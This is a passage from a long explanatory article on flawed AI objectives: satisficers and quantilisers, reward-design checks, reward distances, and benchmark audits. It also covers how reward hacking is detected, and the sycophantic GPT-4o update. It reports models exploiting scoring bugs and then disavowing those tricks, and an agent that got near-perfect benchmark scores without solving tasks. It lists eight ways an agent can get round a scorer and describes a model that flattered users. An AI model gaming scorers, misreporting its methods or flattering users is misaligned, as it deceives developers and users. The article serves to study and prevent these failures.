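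A commenter, BruceyB, gives an example in which a satisficer can reach its target only by becoming a maximiser. A game show contestant wants her expected winnings to be at least 9 paperclips. If she loses a coin toss, she gets 8. If she wins, she can take 9 or turn them down and get 10. She knows that as a satisficer she would take the 9, so her expected winnings before the toss are 8.5. If she became a maximiser before the toss, she would hold out for the 10, which would raise her expected winnings to 9.

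She could avoid this by choosing a whole strategy in advance and sticking to it, but only the maximiser's strategy reaches her level. If several strategies reached it, she could choose among them in some other way.

Other commenters note that a satisficer that already expects to reach its target level gains nothing by changing. Armstrong replies that becoming a maximiser would satisfy it too, so it would be indifferent between changing and staying the same. "Want" in the title is therefore too strong for many cases, but indifference is not very reassuring when one of the options that meet the target is dangerous.

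Another reply puts the threshold inside the utility, which could be 1 if there are at least 9 paperclips and 0 otherwise. This prevents some strange choices, such as taking a one-in-a-million chance of ten million paperclips. The expected number of paperclips is 10, enough for Armstrong's satisficer, but the expected utility on the new scale is only 0.000001. However, the system now maximises its probability of having at least 9 paperclips, so it might recount them forever to raise that probability from 99.9% to 99.99%. Giving a utility of 1 only for 9 or 10 paperclips would remove the benefit of making millions, but the system would still have a reason to become more certain.

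Having several goals doesn't necessarily help either because, as Armstrong notes, we can combine their margins into one number. For the courier firm, this number is the smaller of 50 − minutes and 4 − recorded events, and a plan is acceptable if it is at least 0. Plans B and C both score 0 and plan D scores 4, so a satisficer that became a maximiser of this margin would choose D.

A satisficer that can't rewrite itself might still build a maximiser to help it, and the maximiser could keep going after the satisficer had reached the level it was aiming for. The objection is most serious for systems that can modify themselves or build other systems. It matters much less for a satisficer that can only choose among trips that drivers already make.

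### Quantilisers

A quantiliser specifies how to choose among the good options. Jessica Taylor proposed the idea in a paper that she presented at a workshop in 2016. MIRI's *New paper* (2015), an announcement by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, where she worked, describes it as a way to formalise satisficing. It works like this:

1. Choose a base distribution, which gives each option a probability. It could describe how often people choose each one.
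2. Rank the options by their score.
3. Starting from the best, keep options until their probabilities add up to q. If the last one doesn't fit, keep only part of its probability.
4. Pick one of these at random, in proportion to the probabilities kept.

Suppose the firm uses its drivers' present habits as the base, scores plans by minutes + 3 × recorded events, and sets q to 0.1. D accounts for 1% of trips and C for 19%, so the best-scoring 10% consists of all of D's share and 9 percentage points of C's. The quantiliser therefore chooses D with probability 10% and C with probability 90%.

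| q | Chance of choosing D | Average recorded score | Average actual score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 56.6 | 57 |
| 0.5 | 2% | 53.2 | 54 |
| 0.2 | 5% | 48.9 | 51 |
| 0.1 | 10% | 47.8 | 52 |
| 0.01 | 100% | 28.0 | 70 |

At q = 1 the quantiliser copies the drivers, and at q = 0.01 it always chooses D, like a maximiser. The best value here is 0.2, where the quantiliser never chooses A or B and chooses C 95% of the time.

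The main attraction is a limit on harm. Let D(a) be the probability of option a under the base distribution and Q(a) its probability under the quantiliser. Step 4 divides the probabilities kept by q, so no option becomes more than 1/q times as likely:

Q(a) ≤ D(a)/q

Let h(a) be the harm from option a, which is never negative. Multiplying both sides by h(a) and adding up over all options gives

expected harm under the quantiliser ≤ (1/q) × expected harm under the base distribution

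The limit holds however badly the designer chose the score, because the proof doesn't use the score. A 0.1-quantiliser causes at most 10 times the base's expected harm, and a 0.01-quantiliser at most 100 times. In the courier example, D has 14 braking events that the sensors miss, an average of 0.14 per trip under present habits. At q = 0.2 the average rises to 0.7, which is exactly the limit of five times, because all of the hidden harm is in the best-scoring plan.

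This also suggests how to choose q. If auditors find 0.14 hidden events per trip and the firm could tolerate 0.7, it can set q to 0.14/0.7 = 0.2. The firm only needs to measure how its drivers behave now, whereas early stopping requires measuring the true score as the pressure increases. But an audit can easily miss rare harms. If the firm audits 100 trips, there is a 37% chance that none of them uses plan D, in which case it would conclude that there were no hidden events.

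Best-of-n sampling has a similar limit, since n draws can make an option at most n times as likely. With n = 5, the average actual score is 53.1, compared with 51 for the quantiliser at q = 0.2. Both choose D about 5% of the time, but best-of-5 still chooses A or B about a third of the time. Taylor proved that quantilising is the best strategy under this kind of limit on harm. It makes the best-scoring options as likely as the limit allows before it gives any probability to worse ones.

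Quantilising also offers a possible answer to Armstrong. Handing a decision to a maximiser may be a good way to reach a threshold, but a quantiliser will rarely do this if such delegation is rare in the base distribution. However, if people already delegate many decisions to powerful optimising software, a base distribution drawn from what people normally do will include a lot of delegation.

### When the base distribution is unsafe

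A limit of ten times the usual harm is useful only if the usual harm is small. If drivers used D on 10% of trips instead of 1%, a 0.1-quantiliser would choose D every time. The limit would still hold, at 14 hidden events per trip, but it would rule out nothing. If one trip in a million in the base distribution ends in a fatal accident, a 0.01-quantiliser could raise the chance to one in ten thousand.

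Like a KL penalty, quantilising limits how often good but rare options are chosen. If an excellent route is used on 0.1% of trips, a 0.1-quantiliser can raise that to at most 1%.

Repeated choices weaken the limit further. Suppose harm occurs only if a van's sensors are off three days running, because the firm then misses a warning about the brakes. If drivers choose plans independently each day, the chance under present habits is 1% × 1% × 1%, or one in a million. A 0.1-quantiliser that chooses separately each day raises this to 10% × 10% × 10%, or one in a thousand, a thousandfold increase. The firm could instead quantilise over three-day plans, which would again limit the increase in risk to ten times. But there are many more three-day plans to compare, and good combinations are rarer.

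*Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends quantilising to Markov decision processes and gives a polynomial-time algorithm for finding the policy. This generalises the case of repeated games in which the costs of different rounds are independent. The missed brake warning does not fit that case because it depends on what happened on all three days.

The 1/q limit also requires that the effects left out of the score are never beneficial. *How useful is quantilization for mitigating specification-gaming?* (Carey, 2019) examines what happens when this condition fails. Suppose half of the drivers' trips have a hidden benefit equivalent to saving 10 minutes, and the other half have a hidden harm equivalent to losing 10 minutes. These effects average 0, so the base looks harmless. If the harmful trips have the better scores, a 0.5-quantiliser chooses only those trips and loses the equivalent of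 10 minutes every time.

Carey proves that if hidden costs have a limit but hidden benefits don't, either maximising or copying the base gives the best guarantee, and quantilising gives a weaker one. If neither has a limit, only copying the base guarantees anything. These are worst-case results, so a quantiliser may still do well without a guarantee.

### Quantilisers in three games

Carey tested this on three simulated tasks, each with a flawed reward. In the first, a car had to climb out of a valley as quickly as possible, but its reward was how far to the right it was. In the second, a one-legged robot had to keep moving forward without falling, but its reward was how far it leaned forward. In the third, a pinball game, a player could raise the score by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which Carey counted as cheating.

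The base distributions came from 901, 3,835 and 380 recordings of people performing the tasks. Carey trained networks to imitate the best-scoring fraction of the recordings, and compared these networks with one that imitated every recording and with reinforcement learning on the flawed reward.

In all three cases, reinforcement learning got high scores on the flawed reward but did badly at the actual task, and the quantilisers beat it. With the one-legged robot, a 0.01-quantiliser also did much better than plain imitation, while larger values of q made little difference. In the other two tasks, including pinball, the only task where the 1/q limit applied, the quantilisers did somewhat worse than imitation.

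The limit applies to an exact quantiliser, but these networks learned from a sample of recordings and imitated them imperfectly. Selection can make that sample very small. The best 1% of 380 pinball recordings is about four games, compared with 38 recordings for the robot. So the tests are decent evidence that quantilising is safer than maximising a bad reward, but they include only one case where it was clearly more useful than imitation.

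### Passing a target from step to step

A designer can also give the system a target range to stay within. *Non-maximizing policies that fulfill multi-criterion aspirations in expectation* (Dima, Fischer and colleagues, 2024) describes how to do this when the system makes many decisions. The range applies to the expected total of some measure, such as parcels delivered in a shift. The system needs a model of its environment in which it never returns to an earlier state, so that it can work backwards to calculate which totals are possible after each action.

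Suppose the firm wants a van to deliver between 42 and 46 parcels on average. Depending on later decisions, the expected total is between 28 and 40 if the van starts in the villages, and between 44 and 60 if it starts in the town centre.

1. The system picks any action it likes as a candidate, say the villages.
2. It moves the target range just far enough to fit what this action allows, which gives 36 to 40.
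3. This is too low, so it also picks an action that can compensate. For the town centre, the nearest range of the same width is 44 to 48.
4. It chooses the villages with probability 1/4 and the centre with probability 3/4. The lower ends then average 42 and the upper ends 46, as required.

Suppose the system randomly chooses the villages, so its target is now 36 to 40 parcels. The main road is equally likely to be open or closed. If it is open, the van can expect to deliver 34 to 46 parcels, and if it is closed, 22 to 34. The system sets a new target of 42 to 46 in the first case and 30 to 34 in the second. These average 36 to 40, so any actions that stay within the new ranges also meet the earlier target on average. The system then repeats the procedure from the new state. If a range is too wide to fit what is possible, the system shrinks it.

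With a threshold, the target range runs up to the highest total possible. Suppose the firm wants at least 20 parcels and the van's highest expected total is 40, so the range is 20 to 40. A bridge is equally likely to be open or closed. The van's expected total can be anywhere from 0 to 72 if it is open, and from 0 to 8 if it is closed. Dima and colleagues' method sets the target at 44 to 64 if the bridge is open and 4 to 8 if it is closed. With the bridge open, 72 parcels would then be too many, whereas an ordinary satisficer could still aim for 72 because that would meet any threshold it might have. The method therefore avoids maximising in more situations than a threshold does, although it still accepts the maximum of 8 when the bridge is closed.

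The same procedure works with several measures at once. The target is then a region instead of a range, and the system doesn't have to combine the measures into one score. The amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of possible transitions between states, so it could still be large.

Because step 1 allows any action, the designer can add other criteria there, such as staying close to how people usually act or avoiding states from which the system could make its surroundings very unpredictable. Dima and colleagues recommend using these criteria to make some actions more likely than others, because choosing the action with the best safety score would bring back the problems of maximising.

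The method doesn't protect against a bad measurement. If the courier firm asks for 40 to 44 minutes and at most 4 recorded braking events on average, using D on 40% of days and C on the rest meets both requirements. This mixture averages 41.2 minutes and no recorded braking events, but 5.6 actual ones. A preference for what drivers usually do would make it less likely.

Dima and colleagues prove that the system meets its target if its model is right. Their numerical experiments used small random environments to estimate how much computation the method needs, and didn't test whether it prevents harm. They also mention preliminary results with reinforcement learning for a single measure, which suggest that the system could learn what is possible instead of calculating it.

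### From small tests to language models

These tests were much smaller in scale than current AI systems. Carey used small games, and neither Carey nor Dima and colleagues tested a language model or an agent that uses software tools. Their results therefore can't show how much safer, or how much less useful, quantilising or target ranges would make such a system.

In principle, a developer could easily quantilise a language model's answers by generating 100, scoring them with a reward model and picking one of the best ten at random. The closest evidence comes from Gao and colleagues, who found that quality rose and then slowly fell with best-of-n sampling. A quantiliser might behave similarly, but they didn't test one.

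An agent that takes many actions is harder to quantilise. If it chooses separately at each of 50 steps with q = 0.5, a particular sequence of actions can become 2⁵⁰ (about a million billion) times as likely as it was without quantilising. Choosing among whole attempts at the task would reduce this factor to 2, but the agent would need several complete attempts to choose from. Unless it can simulate them accurately, it has to carry them out, and any harm they cause happens before it chooses.

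## Checking an objective before it is used

It is better to find a flaw in an objective before using it than to rely on limiting how hard the system optimises, which can reduce the harm. Some flaws can be found on paper, before a system is trained. Knox, Allievi and colleagues (2021), in *Reward (Mis)design for Autonomous Driving*, proposed eight checks and applied them to the rewards in 19 published papers about teaching cars to drive by reinforcement learning. They examined ten of the papers closely and could calculate scores for particular trips in nine of those.

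### Ranking a few trips by hand

A designer can test a reward by choosing two outcomes that everyone would rank the same way and checking whether the better one scores higher. Knox and colleagues compared a car that drives well until it crashes halfway to its destination with a car that stays parked. Seven of the nine rewards they tested gave the crash the higher score.

It is easy to set a crash penalty too low. Suppose a car earns 10 points per kilometre on a 10-kilometre trip and loses 20 points if it crashes. Crashing halfway scores 50 − 20 = 30, and staying parked scores 0. A car trained on this reward may still learn to drive safely, because a completed trip scores 100. But until it can drive safely, the reward still encourages it to set off.

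For the courier firm, plan D is the obvious plan to test, since it should rank last. If each braking event counts as 3 minutes, it does rank last when the manager scores the plans on what happens on the road. But it ranks first on the recorded figures, which are all the firm's software will receive, so the check works only if the designer uses those figures.

The designer can look for overlooked cases like D by asking, for each measurement, how a driver could improve it without driving any better.

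### What the weights imply

The firm can also check its weight of 3 against the manager's earlier answers. He preferred a 44-minute trip with no braking events to a 40-minute trip with one. At this weight those trips score 44 and 43, so the rougher trip ranks first. The firm's objective fails this check too, although a weight between 4 and 5 would pass.

The terms can also overlap. In an example from Knox and colleagues, a reward that penalises both collisions and repair costs penalises damage to the car twice. Leaving out a term is the same as giving it a weight of zero, so a reward for progress that has no term for passenger comfort does not penalise rough acceleration. The 2021 version of the study treats a missing term as a warning sign, while the journal version, *Reward (Mis)design for autonomous driving* (2023), counts it as a failure.

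Weights also imply an acceptable level of risk. Suppose the designer of the driving reward raises the crash penalty from 20 points to 200. Crashing halfway now scores −150, which is rightly worse than staying parked. But a car that completes three trips in five and crashes halfway through the other two scores 300 − 300 = 0, the same as a parked car. That car drives 40 kilometres and crashes twice, so driving scores higher than staying parked for any car that averages more than 20 kilometres between crashes. The break-even distance is the penalty divided by the points per kilometre, so requiring 100,000 kilometres between crashes would take a penalty of a million points.

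Knox and colleagues calculated break-even distances for the nine rewards and compared them with a rough estimate for drunk American drivers aged 16 and 17. Even under the strictest reward, a car could crash 2,000 times as often as those drivers and still break even. The estimate for drunk drivers could be badly wrong, but it is unlikely to be off by that much. One of the nine rewards came from work on a racing game, where the standards of real roads don't apply.

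One objection is that a large penalty for crashing might teach a car never to move, because it crashes on almost every trip early in training. Knox and colleagues suggest writing down the true penalty, training with a smaller one at first, and raising it to the true value as the car improves.

### Hints and profitable loops

A designer can also check whether each term measures a result or a way of getting it. In 13 of the 19 papers, the reward clearly included hints about how to drive, such as staying near the centre of the lane or not changing lanes. A penalty for changing lanes also discourages a car from moving away from a pedestrian who is behaving unpredictably. Eight of the ten papers that Knox and colleagues examined closely were among these 13, and none of the eight separated the hints from the true reward or discussed whether the hints were safe in the way that potential-based bonuses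 are.

Rewards given as hints at every step can lead an agent to move in loops. Before training, the designer can check for this by adding up the reward along a path that returns to its start and comparing it with the reward for completing the task. *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) describes a reward, written by a language model, that gave a simulated agent 0.02 for every step forward. The agent learned to walk in circles and completed its task only about 5% of the time. If turning carries no penalty, each lap around a square of four cells gives 0.08. If completing the task gives 1, 50 extra steps give the agent as much reward as finishing.

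For a small environment, the designer can list the states and moves and use a standard shortest-path algorithm to find every state from which a loop that yields a net reward is possible. Some of these loops are harmless. For example, a van that returns to the depot after each round of deliveries should be rewarded for every round, so the designer still has to check what each loop achieves.

### Tuning a reward by trial and error

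Knox and colleagues found no catastrophic loops in the driving papers, perhaps because the researchers had already removed them by trial and error. All eight teams that described their methods had trained a car, watched how it drove, and adjusted the reward until they were satisfied. In *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design* (2023), Booth, Knox and colleagues reported that 92% of the 24 experts they surveyed had designed their latest reward this way.

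A reward can become overfitted to one learning algorithm. Booth and colleagues tested this in a small grid game with food in one corner and water in another. The agent's aim is to be fed for as many of 200 steps as possible. It can eat only when it isn't thirsty, gets hungry as soon as it stops eating, and becomes thirsty with a probability of 0.1 at each step. Each reward consisted of four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or fed and thirsty or not thirsty.

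Booth and colleagues trained agents on rewards from a pool of 5,196 such rewards, using different discount factors, learning rates and algorithms. They ranked the rewards by how long the agents stayed fed. The rankings were largely uncorrelated across set-ups, and a reward that was among the best with one discount factor could be among the worst with another.

They then asked 30 experts to choose an algorithm, its settings and a reward for the game. 68% of the experts overfitted the reward to their algorithm or settings: a different reward would have done worse with the algorithm and settings they chose, but better across a wider range of them. 53% wrote a reward whose best policy was not the intended one, even though the game was simple.

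Booth and colleagues trace some of these mistakes to experts judging how good each situation was by itself, even though the algorithm adds up rewards over time. As an invented example, suppose the reward is −1 when the agent is hungry and thirsty, 0.5 when it is hungry but not thirsty, and 1 when it is fed. The order looks sensible, but an agent that never eats can score higher than one that does. Suppose an agent that goes back and forth between food and water spends 8 of every 20 steps fed, 6 hungry but not thirsty, and 6 hungry and thirsty. It averages (8 + 3 − 6)/20 = 0.25 per step. An agent that never leaves the water is hungry but not thirsty about 90% of the time and hungry and thirsty the other 10%, so it averages about 0.45 − 0.1 = 0.35.

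Knox and colleagues accept tuning in two cases. A designer can tune hints that are separate from the true reward, and can correct the true reward if they change their mind about what they want after seeing how an agent behaves.

Checking someone else's reward requires a full description of it. Only one of the ten papers thoroughly described the reward, the discount factor, the conditions that end a trip and the length of a time step. The length of a time step matters because, if a car receives a fixed reward at every step, halving the length doubles its reward per minute while the crash penalty stays the same.

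### A priority rule that reverses its priorities

Some objectives use different formulas in different cases, and the designer can check them by trying a few inputs for each case. *EvoIdeator* (2026) trains a language model to write research proposals. Another model judges each proposal against nine yes-or-no criteria, of which five are primary (grounding, feasibility, problem, risk and method) and four are secondary (layout, writing, innovation and length). The paper describes the reward as a strict hierarchy, in which a proposal must satisfy the primary criteria before the secondary ones count.

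Under the formula, if a proposal meets at least four primary criteria, its reward is the number of primary criteria it meets. Otherwise, its reward is the number of criteria it meets out of all nine.

| Primary criteria met | Secondary criteria met | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4 | 5 |
| 4 | 4 | 4 |
| 3 | 4 | 7 |
| 2 | 4 | 6 |
| 0 | 4 | 4 |

A perfect proposal gets 5, but one that fails two primary criteria can get 7, the highest possible reward. Fixing one of those two failures lowers the reward from 7 to 4. A proposal that meets no primary criteria can score as high as one that meets four.

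This doesn't look like a misprint, because the paper's explanation of both cases matches the formula, though the training code could still differ. After one round of revision, the trained model's proposals met an average of 3.2 primary criteria, compared with 2.7 for the untrained model. With averages this low, many proposals probably never reached the point where the reward drops, so the flaw may have had little effect, though it would matter more for a better model.

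A simple fix is to give 5 points for each primary criterion and 1 for each secondary one. All four secondary criteria together are then worth less than one primary criterion.

### Distances between reward functions

If a designer has a second reward to compare with the first, a distance can measure how much the two disagree. Comparing their numbers directly would be misleading, because harmless changes such as rescaling a reward or adding a potential-based bonus alter the numbers. In 2020, Adam Gleave and colleagues proposed EPIC, a distance that ignores such changes and is computed in three steps.

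1. Correct each reward so that potential-based bonuses cancel out. The corrected reward for moving from s to s′ by action a is r(s, a, s′) plus the average of γr(s′, A, S′) − r(s, A, S′) − γr(S, A, S′), where A is a random action and S and S′ are random states.
2. Calculate the correlation ρ between the two corrected rewards over a chosen set of steps. Multiplying a reward by a positive number doesn't affect the correlation. Adding a constant doesn't either, so EPIC also ignores constants, which is safe only if all policies run for the same number of steps.
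3. The distance is √((1 − ρ)/2), which is 0 for perfect agreement and 1 for perfect disagreement.

The courier firm chooses between plans only once, so there are no bonuses to remove and only the last two steps matter. The table compares its scores on the recorded figures with those on the actual figures, at a weight of 3.

| Trips used in the comparison | Correlation | Distance |
|---|---|---|
| Plans A, B and C only | 1 | 0 |
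| Drivers' present habits | 0.55 | 0.47 |
| All four plans equally | −0.69 | 0.92 |

Gleave and colleagues prove that a small distance limits regret, as long as the comparison covers the steps that the policies would take. If the firm leaves plan D out of the comparison, the distance is 0, but D still has the best recorded score. Choosing D gives the firm an actual score of 70 instead of C's 50, a regret of 20 minutes.

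EPIC doesn't account for how the environment works, so it can find a difference between rewards that always rank policies the same way. The two rewards for the slippery grid are an example, because each step earns the same on average under both. In 2023, Joar Skalse and colleagues proposed a family of distances called STARC, which use the probabilities of each next state to remove such differences. They prove that a small STARC distance limits regret, and that if the distance is large, there are two policies for which switching to the one that scores better on the first reward greatly lowers the score on the second.

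Both methods need a reference reward, and they can measure how far an objective is from what people want only if that reference is the true objective. The courier firm could fill in the table only because it knew about D's 14 braking events, and a firm that knew this would have little need to compute a distance to find out that something was wrong. Distances are therefore most useful in research, where the true reward is known, or for measuring how much two candidate rewards disagree.

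A designer without a reference can ask people to compare outcomes instead. *Towards Improving Reward Design in RL* (2025) proposes a metric for how well a reward agrees with someone's preferences between sets of trajectories (records of what a system did). A very simple version counts the pairs that the person and the reward rank in the same order. The manager ranks the plans C, B, A, D, and the recorded scores rank them D, C, B, A, so they agree on three of the six pairs. The paper warns that such a metric can mislead if the stated preferences don't reflect what the person thinks.

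### Test suites that reject good work

Developers also compare models by running tests on the code the models write. SWE-bench Verified contains 500 problems from open-source software. For each problem, a model reads a description and changes the code. The model passes if the changed code passes tests that the model can't see.

OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 problems that its model o3 had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each one. They found serious flaws in 59.4% of the problems:

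- In 35.5%, the tests were too narrow and demanded details that the description didn't mention. One required a function with a particular name.
- In 18.8%, the tests were too wide and checked for extra features. One description covered a single bug, but the tests covered three.
- The remaining 5.1% had other flaws.

The audit covered problems that a strong model had trouble with, so the share of flawed problems is probably lower among the other 362. Even if those were all sound, flawed problems would make up about 16% of the benchmark. A model that failed every flawed problem and solved the rest would score about 84%, and the best score at the time was 80.9%. Models had also seen some of the problems and solutions in training. GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that OpenAI considered almost impossible, and in at least one case its reasoning included details from a later release of the software.

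OpenAI recommended a newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, but withdrew the recommendation after auditing that benchmark too. In the audit, reported in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, an automatic filter flagged 286 of the 731 public tasks. AI agents supervised by a researcher judged 200 of these to be broken (27.4% of the public tasks), while engineers judged 249 to be broken (34.1%). The flaws were tests that were too strict, task descriptions that left out requirements or pointed to the wrong behaviour, and tests that checked too little. The engineers named tests that checked too little as the main problem in 9.4% of tasks, compared with 4.1% for the agents.

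The best models passed 80.3% of SWE-bench Pro, or about 587 tasks. If 249 tasks are broken, only 482 are sound, so at least 105 of those passes came from broken tasks. The agents counted fewer broken tasks, which lowers the minimum to 56. A model can still solve a broken task correctly if it guesses the unstated requirement, but the total no longer measures how many problems the model solved.

A developer can find many of these flaws by submitting answers whose correct result is already known.

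| Submission | Correct result | What a wrong result reveals |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing at all | Fail | Credit for doing nothing |
| The reference solution | Pass | Faulty tests or set-up |
| A different correct solution | Pass | Tests that are too narrow or too wide |
| A deliberately incomplete solution | Fail | Tests that check too little |

Testing with the reference solution isn't enough, because it always uses the function name that the tests expect. Submitting nothing is the easiest of these checks, and even published benchmarks can fail it. *Establishing Best Practices in Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* found implementation flaws in more than half of the benchmarks it reviewed. It lists τ-bench as one in which an agent could pass by doing nothing.

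### Scores without any solutions

An accurate test can still give the wrong score if the system being tested can interfere with it. *How a Berkeley team broke 8 major AI benchmarks* (Buntz, 2026) describes an agent that researchers built to look for ways to score well without doing the work. The agent solved no tasks, but it scored 100% on five of eight benchmarks, roughly 100% on a sixth, about 98% on GAIA and 73% on OSWorld.

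The same team followed this with a scan of ten benchmarks. Wang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Do Androids Dream of Breaking the Game?*, report 219 flaws and near-perfect scores on nine of the ten. They sort the flaws into eight kinds:

- the agent and the scorer share an environment
- the agent can reach the answers
- the scorer runs code that the agent supplies
- the agent's output can influence an AI judge
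- the scorer matches text too loosely
- the scoring logic has gaps
- the scorer trusts results that the agent could have altered
- the agent has more permissions than it needs

A shared environment and misplaced trust in results were the most common causes of the near-perfect scores. The courier firm's braking record also involves misplaced trust in results.

These results show that cheating was possible, but not that models with high published scores had cheated. A count of flaws also reveals little, because most flaws affected either one task or every task in a benchmark. Fixing one flaw that affects every task may matter more than fixing a hundred that each affect a single task.

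Wang and colleagues also tried to repair the benchmarks. One round of patches blocked nearly all of the original exploits, but a second scan found new ones. The share of tasks open to cheating had fallen by more than half on only four benchmarks. Two more rounds on those four brought the share below 10% on all of them and to zero on two. On the other benchmarks, patches to the code were easy to get round because the original design did not properly separate the agent from the scorer. A share of zero means only that this scanner found no more exploits. The same coding agent, Claude Code, did both the scanning and the patching, so a flaw that it tends to miss could survive every round.

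## Recognising a flawed objective from a system's behaviour

Checks before training miss some flaws in an objective, so developers also look for signs of them in the system's behaviour. One of the clearest is a proxy score that improves while an independent measure of the same goal gets worse.

### Comparing the proxy with an independent measure

Suppose the courier firm starts to pay drivers by their recorded score, where lower is better and each braking event counts as 3 minutes. Suppose also that more and more drivers turn off their sensors, and that the numbers following the other plans shrink in proportion.

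| Plan D's share of trips | Recorded score | Actual score | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 56.6 | 57.0 | 0.4 |
| 5% | 55.4 | 57.5 | 2.1 |
| 20% | 51.1 | 59.5 | 8.4 |
| 50% | 42.4 | 63.4 | 21.0 |

The firm's own figures show steady improvement, but if it also sends auditors on some trips, it can see the actual score getting worse. The averages change slowly at first. When D's share reaches 5%, the actual score is only half a minute worse than at the start, which is easy to mistake for a week of bad traffic. Comparing the auditor's count with the sensors' count for the same trip works better, because a single trip where the auditor counts 14 events and the sensors count none reveals D. At a 5% share, 20 audited trips have a 64% chance of including such a trip. This assumes that drivers behave normally with an auditor on board, but a driver who knows that the sensors should be on may well leave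 them on that day.

The second measure also has to be free of the first one's flaw. The problem with the legal-reasoning model, whose reward rose while its accuracy fell by 43 points, was easy to detect because the test questions had known answers. A second reward model, trained on judgements from the same people, might have rewarded the extra citations and jargon just as much.

When two measures diverge, either could be wrong. In Pan and colleagues' diabetes simulation, larger models kept patients safer while the "true" reward fell, because that reward put a low price on emergencies compared with insulin. A developer who trusted that reward would have gone back to the worse treatment.

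A training run without any divergence does not prove that the reward is sound, either. EleutherAI's *Investigating reward hacking* describes a set of about 750 coding problems with 26 types of exploit. Qwen 3 models were very slow to learn to exploit the problems unless the researchers explicitly asked them to look for exploits. In other experiments, GPT-OSS models much more readily picked up a general tendency to exploit coding problems. A developer who tried the same problems only on a Qwen model might have concluded that the reward was sound.

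### Tests the system has not seen

A developer can also keep some tests hidden and compare a program's results on them with its results on the visible tests. If a program passes 95% of the visible tests and 70% of the hidden ones, it may have been written to suit the visible ones. But a program written in good faith can also fail a hidden test, especially one that requires something the task description left out. If programs by careful engineers pass 95% of the visible tests and 88% of the hidden ones, the usual gap is 7 points, so only 18 of the first program's 25 points need another explanation.

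The hidden tests must differ from the visible ones in a way that affects the shortcut. If the courier firm sets aside half of its recorded trips and checks the scores on those, plan D still scores 28, because the sensors are off in both halves. AIML-TUDA's *Reward Hacking & SLR-Bench Leaderboard* describes a test that does affect the shortcut. A model is given a few labelled examples and has to write a rule that explains them, such as "plants with purple leaves are toxic". It can pass a simple check by listing the answers instead, such as "plant 1 is toxic, plant 2 is safe". The test then renames the plants. The rule about purple leaves still works, but the list fails because it uses the old names.

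Hidden tests are less useful when a shortcut gives the right outputs. *Hungry hungry reward hackers and how we catch them* reports on GSO, a benchmark that measures how much a model can speed up existing software. On average, 30% of a model's solutions were reward hacks. Some fitted the code to the inputs in the tests, and others removed features to make the software look faster. The correctness tests caught many hacks, but 18% of attempts were hacks that passed.

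*EvilGenie* (Lynch and Rosenfeld, 2025) compares three ways of detecting hacks in programming tasks, and verifies the results against human review: hidden tests, a language model that judges the solution, and a check for changes to the test files. The judge was highly effective in unambiguous cases, and the hidden tests improved detection only minimally. This is a reason to look at how a system got its score as well as at the score, though hidden tests can still help when the judge is wrong about a case that a test would settle.

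### Reading transcripts

A transcript is a record of everything a system wrote and did during a task. Reading transcripts can reveal a trick that nobody thought to test for, which a fixed test can do only by luck. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), from the AI testing organisation METR, reports that models from several developers used such tricks on METR's own tasks. They got impossibly high scores by exploiting bugs in the scoring code or subverting the set-up. The same models disavowed such strategies when asked, so interviewing a model is a poor substitute for reading what it did.

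The less often a system cheats, the more transcripts someone has to read to find a case. If it cheats in 60% of runs, three random transcripts have a 94% chance of including one. If it cheats in 0.8% of runs, 100 transcripts have only a 55% chance, and it takes about 370 to reach 95%.

When cheating raises the score, reading the best-scoring runs first is a far more efficient way to find it than reading runs at random. With the courier firm's present habits, a random sample of 20 trips has an 18% chance of including plan D. The best-scoring 5% of trips consist of all the plan D trips and four times as many plan C trips, so a random sample of 20 from this group has a 99% chance of including plan D. The reader still has to notice that something is wrong, because a trip with no braking events looks like excellent driving unless the record also shows that the sensors were off.

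A flawed objective is harder to recognise in long transcripts, but language models can read many more of them than people can. Lynch and Rosenfeld's results suggest that using language models as judges works when a hack is blatant. It is less clear how a judge should treat borderline cases, such as a program that handles one unusual input separately, which could be a legitimate exception or an answer copied from a test.

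### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that made GPT-4o, then a model in ChatGPT, more sycophantic. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. People had noticed a problem before the update was released, but OpenAI gave more weight to its measurements.

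OpenAI trains its models on several reward signals at once, such as whether an answer is correct, helpful and safe. The update added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT. It also added fresher data and changed how the model used memories of earlier conversations. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI's early assessment was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

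An extra signal can do this even if nobody changes the old one. Suppose, as an invented example, that the main signal gives an honest answer 0.8 and a flattering one 0.6, while users' ratings give them 0.5 and 0.9. If the ratings are added with weight v, the honest answer scores 0.8 + 0.5v and the flattering one 0.6 + 0.9v, so the flattering answer scores higher once v exceeds 0.5.

Before the release, OpenAI's offline evaluations, which are tests on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good, including those of behaviour. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model felt slightly off, but none explicitly reported sycophancy. OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy for some time, but none of the tests it used to decide on releases measured it. Given the positive results, OpenAI released the update despite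 the testers' impressions.

The A/B test was weaker evidence than it looked, because OpenAI's measures in these tests include thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, and the update had trained the model on the same kind of rating. A model that had learned to please users would probably do well. The testers' impressions were vague, but they depended less on the new training signal.

OpenAI completed the release on Friday 25 April. By Sunday, it could see from monitoring early use and feedback that the model wasn't behaving as intended. It changed the model's standing instructions that night and on Monday started to restore the previous version, which took about 24 hours. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* reports that users had complained the model was obsequious.

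Users therefore helped to expose within days a flaw the tests had missed. But users can complain only after they have received a bad answer, and about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*. People who enjoy flattery also have little reason to complain about it. Other flaws are invisible to the people they affect. A patient whom the health-care software ranked too low would probably never have known there was a score.

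OpenAI later said it would test for sycophancy before releases, let concerns about behaviour block a release even when the measurements looked good, and sometimes ask volunteers to try a model first. Its explanation of the cause is plausible, but it published no experiment that removed one change at a time, so it remains uncertain how much the thumbs signal contributed.

### One model with three time horizons

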